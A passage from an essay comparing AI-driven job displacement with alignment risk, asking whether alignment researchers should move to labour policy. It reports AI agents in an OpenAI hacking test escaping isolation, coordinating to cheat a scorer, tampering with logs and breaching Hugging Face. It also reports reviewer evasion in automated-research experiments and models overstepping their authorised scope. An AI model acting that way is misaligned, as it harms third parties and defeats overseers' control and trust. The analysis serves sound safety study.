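Layoff announcements give a more dramatic impression. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts for which employers cite AI. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports the firm's totals as 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The total for the first eleven months of the year was 142,393, which is fewer than the number of people who made a first claim for unemployment benefit in Thanksgiving week.

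These announcements are weak evidence of displacement. A company may not carry out the cuts, and it chooses which reason to give. Investors would probably rather hear that AI has made staff unnecessary than that the company hired too many people or lost customers. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says AI wasn't good enough before December 2025 to do the jobs that companies said they were cutting because of it, though he has his own reasons for defending AI. The count itself also looks unreliable, because it fell by a factor of 30 between May and October without a comparable drop in what AI can do.

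The count can also be too low, because an insurer that stops hiring clerks has no layoffs to announce. The count would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

Andy Challenger told Marketplace that the companies blaming AI for job cuts had mostly been in technology, but that in November Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate alluded to AI when they announced large cuts. This spread beyond technology may matter more than the total. If other insurers follow and the clerks who lost their jobs are still out of work a year later, that would be much better evidence of displacement than the announcements.

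The share of firms using AI is another guide to how much displacement could still come. In the Census Bureau's business survey, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to the think tank Employ America. Goldman Sachs, citing the same survey, put the figure at 25% in December 2026. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI, so an insurer that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its claims processing.

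People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting them. In the previous year 11% had cut staff, and only a fraction of those called AI a major reason. Growing firms may be readier to buy new technology, so the survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs. But it does make it unsafe to assume that the three-quarters of firms not yet using AI will cut jobs in proportion when they start.

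### The break-in at Hugging Face

Misaligned AI has probably harmed fewer people than slower hiring has, but AI's role in the harm is easier to establish. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

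OpenAI allowed three outside investigators to work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarised the findings in a post of the same title. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work in its own sealed environment, used the board. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seemed, to find out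 how the scorer worked.

This was misalignment because OpenAI wanted to know how well the models could hack their assigned targets, but the agents pursued a high score by other means, much as a claims agent might close claims without reading them to reduce the backlog. The agents worked together and harmed another company. OpenAI says they acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, and the security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

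Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were hostile or trying to take power. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents still caused a serious breach.

The harm reached Hugging Face because of poor containment. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards after the event, and they might have detected the attack without stopping it.

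A properly sealed test environment would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had agents that cheated and tried to alter logs. The leaky environment would have done no harm if the agents had kept to their task. So the incident gives OpenAI reason both to hire security engineers and to keep its alignment researchers. OpenAI plans to do both kinds of work. It wants to harden its research network, monitor the reasoning that models write down before they act, and change how it trains and audits them.

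We can't tell from the incident how often agents misbehave in ordinary work such as processing insurance claims, because these agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. About 500 of the 1,200 also apparently didn't join the attack. Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its own models during misconfigured evaluations.

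Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's decision is in one way clearer evidence about alignment, because it didn't depend on a leak. The problem therefore persisted two months after the break-in, although this time the company acted before release. Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was without knowing how often the model overstepped and what it did.

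### If automation comes quickly or slowly

The harm so far is a poor guide to priorities, because either problem could become much larger. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that if the current trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute published a much slower forecast the same month. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

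The two forecasts differ less than their dates suggest, because an AI that can work alone for weeks might replace most claims clerks without matching the best lawyers and architects. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in high expectations, but the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Neither forecast is about unemployment, which also depends on how fast companies adopt AI. Fairlie and Wu note that Anthropic's Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while OpenAI's Altman has said he had expected more job displacement by now. According to Lichtenberg, sceptics of the Goldman forecast say bosses keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output.

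If broad automation is three years away, governments need to start preparing now, but alignment researchers would also have only three years for their own work. If a researcher needs two years to become useful in labour policy and T years remain, switching means giving up T years of alignment research for T − 2 years of useful policy work. Switching does more good only if a year of her policy work is worth more than T/(T − 2) times a year of her alignment research.

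| Years left | Useful years after retraining | How much more valuable each year of adjustment work must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 times |
| 5 | 3 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| 24 (until 2050) | 22 | 1.09 times |

The two-year estimate for retraining is a guess, and some researchers would learn faster. The fast forecast makes adjustment more urgent for governments and economists, who can start at once, but it makes labour policy a worse second career for an alignment researcher. It is no argument against help that needs no retraining, such as spending an afternoon advising a ministry.

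On the slow forecast, alignment researchers would lose little by changing careers. A catastrophe in the next few years is also less likely, so ordinary displacement makes up more of the expected harm over that period. Someone who cares mainly about that harm and has some talent for economics might reasonably put adjustment first. However, 24 years is long enough to train new labour economists, and for governments to respond to job losses as they happen. The slow forecast therefore weakens the case for staying in alignment, but it creates little need for alignment researchers in particular to leave.

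AI's abilities and its use by companies may not advance together. In 2026 AI agents could carry out a coordinated break-in, while about three-quarters of American businesses weren't using AI. If abilities keep growing faster than adoption, dangerous systems will arrive before mass job loss, and alignment should come first, unless AI systems can do much of the remaining research. If abilities instead stall near their present level and companies spend the next decade installing what already exists, many clerks could lose their jobs without AI becoming much more dangerous, and work on adjusting to job loss would come first.

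### Evidence that would change the ranking

The clearest sign that adjustment should get higher priority would be a rise in dismissals of experienced workers in exposed occupations, compared with similar workers elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such rise in their data, though they cite suggestive evidence from California that exposed workers with degrees are being laid off more often. Another sign would be a rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2027 large enough for Fairlie and Wu's method to detect.

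Researchers could also look at exposed jobs that must be done on site. Hiring of beginners should have fallen in these jobs too if AI caused the decline, but not if remote work did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that when researchers use the seemingly more direct method of comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, they have trouble separating AI's effects from whatever led the firms to adopt it.

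The urgency of alignment work depends largely on why the OpenAI agents behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. If investigators traced the cheating to one run and it disappeared after retraining, the problem would seem manageable with companies' existing staff, and the case for moving some researchers to work on adjustment to automation would be stronger. If the cheating returned in later models despite the fixes, or appeared in ordinary products with normal safeguards, alignment would become more urgent. The problem would be worse still if agents behaved well only when they could tell that someone was testing them.

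Evidence about jobs is also much easier to get. Government agencies publish employment figures every month, and independent economists can check one another's work. Outsiders' information about the agents comes mostly from the companies that built them and from three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. A year of stable employment figures would be good evidence that mass displacement hadn't begun, but a year without reported break-ins would be much weaker evidence that AI systems had become better aligned.

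## What alignment researchers could contribute to social adjustment

A sharp rise in job losses wouldn't by itself show that alignment researchers should be the people to respond. Economists use comparative advantage to decide who should do which work. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if she gives up less of other valuable work by doing it than anyone else would, even if others would do the job better. The numbers in this table are invented.

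| | Alignment work in a year | Adjustment work in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 10 units | 4 units |
| Economist | 1 unit | 6 units |

If the researcher spends a year on adjustment, society gains 4 units of adjustment work and loses 10 units of alignment work. The economist can produce the same 4 units in two-thirds of a year, during which she could have done only 0.67 units of alignment work. Society therefore loses 2.5 units of alignment work per unit of adjustment work if the researcher does it, about 15 times the 0.17 units it loses if the economist does. The economist should do the adjustment work even if the researcher is better at both jobs, because a researcher who could produce 8 units of it in a year would still give up 1.25 units of alignment work for each.

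We can use the calculation to decide who should do adjustment work, but not how much of it society needs. If one unit of adjustment is worth three units of alignment, moving the researcher gains work worth 12 units of alignment and loses 10, which is better than leaving her in alignment. But moving an economist instead gains as much and loses far less, so the researcher should move only when no suitable economist is left.

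### When the researcher should move

Suitable economists could run out. If all of them already work on adjustment full time, extra work needs extra people, but those people needn't come from alignment. A funder could hire a statistician, a sociologist or a retired employment official, and most of them would need less retraining than an expert in neural networks.

The researcher should also move if she adds little where she is. By the table's numbers, her alignment work would have to fall from 10 units a year to below 0.67 before she became the better person to move. That is unlikely for an experienced researcher in a field with so few specialists, but someone with an economics degree who has produced little in three years of alignment work may have output closer to the economist's.

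The most realistic exception is work that needs knowledge economists don't have. An economist may know how insurers hire but not what next year's AI agents will be able to do, and she can't learn this just by spending more time on the problem. Even then, the alignment researcher may not have to change jobs. Suppose advising the economist one afternoon a week reduces the researcher's alignment work by 1 unit a year and raises the economist's output from 6 units of adjustment work to 8. The researcher then adds 2 units of adjustment work for each unit of alignment work she gives up, five times the rate if she moved full time.

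### Forecasting which tasks AI will do

People who work on alignment have already helped economists study automation, and they did not have to become labour economists to do so. Eloundou and colleagues estimated how many jobs language models could affect by asking whether a model could halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. One of the four authors, Daniel Rock, is an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and others worked at OpenAI. Some of the people who rated the tasks had reviewed the outputs of OpenAI's models as part of the company's alignment work. These raters knew the models well, but Eloundou and colleagues warned that they came from a narrow range of occupations and might misjudge unfamiliar jobs.

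Safety researchers have also produced evidence that economists use. METR, the group that investigated the OpenAI agents, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had. The tools were from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones. But the trial suggests that an insurer can't rely on its clerks' estimates of how much time an AI agent saves.

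Also in 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test meant to be closer to real jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared work by models and people without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as a person's or better in nearly half the cases. But each task came with clear instructions, whereas a claims clerk spends part of her day finding out what a confused customer wants. Tests like this are more useful for forecasting what AI could do than for forecasting whom an employer will dismiss.

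### Measuring how people use AI

AI companies can see what people ask AI to do, which no labour ministry can. Anthropic's Economic Index, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined with payroll records, began in February 2025 with a study of Claude conversations. Anthropic's staff used a program to group the conversations by subject, so that nobody had to read them individually, and matched the groups to an official American list of occupational tasks. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. They got help with a task in 57% of the conversations and handed the task over to Claude in 43%.

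The people who did this first study were mostly from Anthropic's societal impacts team and weren't labour economists. Economists have since taken a larger part. The economist Peter McCrory helped lead a September 2025 report, which found that businesses that connect Claude to their own software hand the task over to it about 77% of the time. That is closer to what the insurer does than chat use is, so the chat figures alone would make displacement look less likely than it is.

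OpenAI hired Duke professor Aaron Chatterji as its chief economist in 2024. He and several other economists, including Harvard's David Deming, studied how people use ChatGPT and found that more than 70% of messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to paid work. Microsoft researchers similarly studied 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant. Neither company needed to take people off alignment to do this, and the economists had more relevant training than alignment researchers.

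Usage records are valuable mainly when combined with other data, such as payroll records. The companies also decide what to publish. Wired reported in December 2025 that an economist had left OpenAI after writing to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Independent access to the data would do more to solve that problem than adding researchers inside the companies.

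### Systems that assist workers

Alignment skills seem most directly useful for design, which involves changing how an AI system behaves. But the best evidence comes from economists and management researchers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied over 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. The assistant seems to have passed on what the best workers did. This helped beginners already employed there, but an employer could later use the assistant to employ fewer people.

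Small design choices can matter a great deal. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students did worse after practising with an ordinary version of GPT-4, but a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. The researchers changed only the model's instructions, using teachers' advice about common mistakes. Someone designing an assistant for trainee claims clerks could do the same, and would need help from an experienced clerk more than from an expert in the internals of neural networks.

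Alignment researchers may have more to offer where instructions aren't enough. In 2024 Myers and colleagues, including the alignment researcher Anca Dragan, trained assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next instead of guessing the person's goal and pursuing it. They tested the method in simple simulated worlds, including a cooking game. An office is much more complicated, and giving a clerk more influence over a claim doesn't give her more say in whether she keeps her job. Still, few labour economists could work on building such assistants, and progress would also help keep people in control of AI.

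### Advising governments

Governments mostly turn to economists for advice on jobs. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had written about AI and wages for several years before ChatGPT appeared, and he advised US senators on the subject in 2023. Anthropic also turned to economists in 2025, when it set up a council that included Tyler Cowen to get outside advice on the economy. Alignment researchers advise governments too, and some work for them, for example at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but the institute's alignment work is about supervising AI systems.

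Employment barely appears even when technical and social researchers plan work together. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 proposals, drawn mostly from discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They include legal liability, support for whistleblowers and tools against political polarisation. None is about employment, which the background section mentions as a subject that economists study. The list left out ideas that had little support or that nobody was available to discuss in depth, so it reflects who took part. The list is decent evidence that this group saw no obvious role for itself in labour policy.

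A ministry designing unemployment insurance could still use a few hours of a researcher's time. If a company claims that its agents can replace half of an office, the researcher could help officials judge whether the agents were tested on realistic cases and whether they fail when a form is incomplete. Officials who accept such claims without checking could prepare for the wrong layoffs.

### Social scientists in alignment research

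*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that training AI to do what people want requires studying how people judge. If judges are biased or easily fooled, a system that learns from their judgments will learn their mistakes. Irving and Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, therefore wanted social scientists to work on AI safety. People sometimes cite the paper as support for moving alignment researchers into social policy, but that is the opposite move, and the paper is not about unemployment.

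Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. Suppose the question is where someone should go on holiday, and one system says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this even if she hadn't thought of passports. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct the errors of judges above some threshold of quality and amplify the errors of those below it. They proposed testing this with experiments in which people played the AI systems, so the experimenters would need no background in machine learning.

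When OpenAI announced the paper, it said it was hiring full-time social scientists for these experiments. A cognitive scientist who later looked for such jobs estimated that there were at most two openings a year, for people who could program and had run large experiments. Irving is now chief scientist at AISI, whose research agenda has a section on human judgment, *Cognitive Science*. The section cites the 2019 paper as an inspiration and includes questions such as whether judges do better if they can discuss an answer before rating it.

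Researchers have run some of the experiments. Early studies at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher described hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judges hadn't read. The judges were right more often after hearing a debate than after hearing a single adviser, though the experiment tested only one kind of question.

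It is less clear whether AI could do the judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that after a debate, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The results may differ because the later experiment guarded against judges who already knew the answer, whereas AI judges could have learned a lot about COVID-19 in training.

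*AI alignment is a human problem*, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, wrote seven years after the original proposal, still calls the human side of alignment "strikingly under-examined". If they are right, even social scientists who want to reduce risks from AI still have work to do in alignment.

### When AI does alignment research

All of this assumes that the researcher's work on AI systems is hard to replace. In August 2026 Anthropic published evidence that AI can do part of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and raising a score without doing what the user wanted. For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked a small, openly available model that had plenty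 of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed existing research. Five others then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and reuse the code, but they couldn't train on a stronger model's answers or see the test questions.

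Each test measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, and the method's score was the geometric mean across three to five tests. If a method closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, the geometric mean would be √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, or 20%. If it closed 40% on one and nothing on the other, the score would be zero, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero.

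The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

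The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and improve their ideas and the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 5 percentage points, luck would raise the top score by about 13 points. Luck wouldn't explain the difference between 85% and 20%, but the chance to keep trying might explain a lot of it. A fairer test would give the researchers the same 48 hours and computers. However, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that the agents didn't lack ideas.

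The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the version on Anthropic's website) reports that scores on an instruction-following test fell after the fixes for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check for lost ability, but that check reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. An insurer might reject an honest claims agent that had become worse at following instructions.

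Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the cheating produced a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Who checks the work

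The faults in the experiment all had public tests, but much of alignment has none, including whether a very capable system would behave well when it could get away with behaving badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

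Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine test results. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If copies of the same agent designed all five and made the same mistake, it could be as high as one in five. Each test might look sound on its own, so a supervisor who didn't see the connection would be far too confident in the combined result.

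*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, is more optimistic, because much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments and people have a good record of judging ordinary science. That fits Chen and colleagues' results. But scientists often correct their mistakes by testing ideas, and nobody can safely test whether a powerful system is misaligned by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Even current systems can surprise their testers. After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

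Some people have already concluded that their work on alignment is less needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

Suppose agents do so much of the researcher's work that she adds only 2 units a year instead of 10. Moving her to adjustment would still sacrifice 2 units of alignment, three times as much as using the economist. If AI also doubled the economist's output on adjustment, using the economist would sacrifice half as much for the same output. The researcher could also do other alignment work, such as designing tests for faults that no test covers yet, checking whether the agents' results depend on a shared mistake, or studying how well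 people catch such mistakes. If that work were worth 12 units a year, moving her would sacrifice more alignment than it did before automation.

This reasoning applies best to people who are good at checking. A researcher whose only skill is devising training methods for well-understood faults now competes with agents that cost $4 an hour, and might do more good by measuring how a claims assistant affects clerks. But researchers should be wary of changing fields because of the August results alone, since the work agents do well is also the easiest to score.

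### Advice for newcomers in 2026

80,000 Hours has broadened its advice while keeping alignment at the top of its priorities. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in May 2026, co-founder Benjamin Todd said he still considered misalignment and loss of control probably the most important and neglected risks from AI. But he didn't want people to think that only technical researchers could help, and he described concentration of power and gradual disempowerment as largely social problems. Organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours were often short of managers, accountants and people who could explain the subject to the public. Todd thought someone without a background in AI could move into such a role, or into policy, within a couple of months.

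Todd was less worried about sudden mass unemployment. He said radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that speeds up this part raises their productivity by perhaps 20% or 30%, and hospitals may respond by hiring more of them. Those figures assume AI makes the analysis two or three times as fast. Even if the analysis took no time, productivity would rise by only 50%. The example is less reassuring about jobs like that of a clerk who spends nine-tenths of her day on forms, because automating the forms completely would let one clerk do the work of ten.

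In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed loss of control among its core problems and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities". Unemployment wasn't among the 13 problems it displayed most prominently. Its recommended careers included both AI policy and technical research.

Newcomers give up less alignment work than experienced researchers do when they choose adjustment, because they haven't yet built up alignment skills. An economics student who might eventually produce either 2 units of alignment work or 5 units of adjustment work a year gives up only 0.4 units of alignment work for each unit of adjustment work. She can study wage insurance or the ownership of AI companies without taking an experienced supervisor away from alignment.
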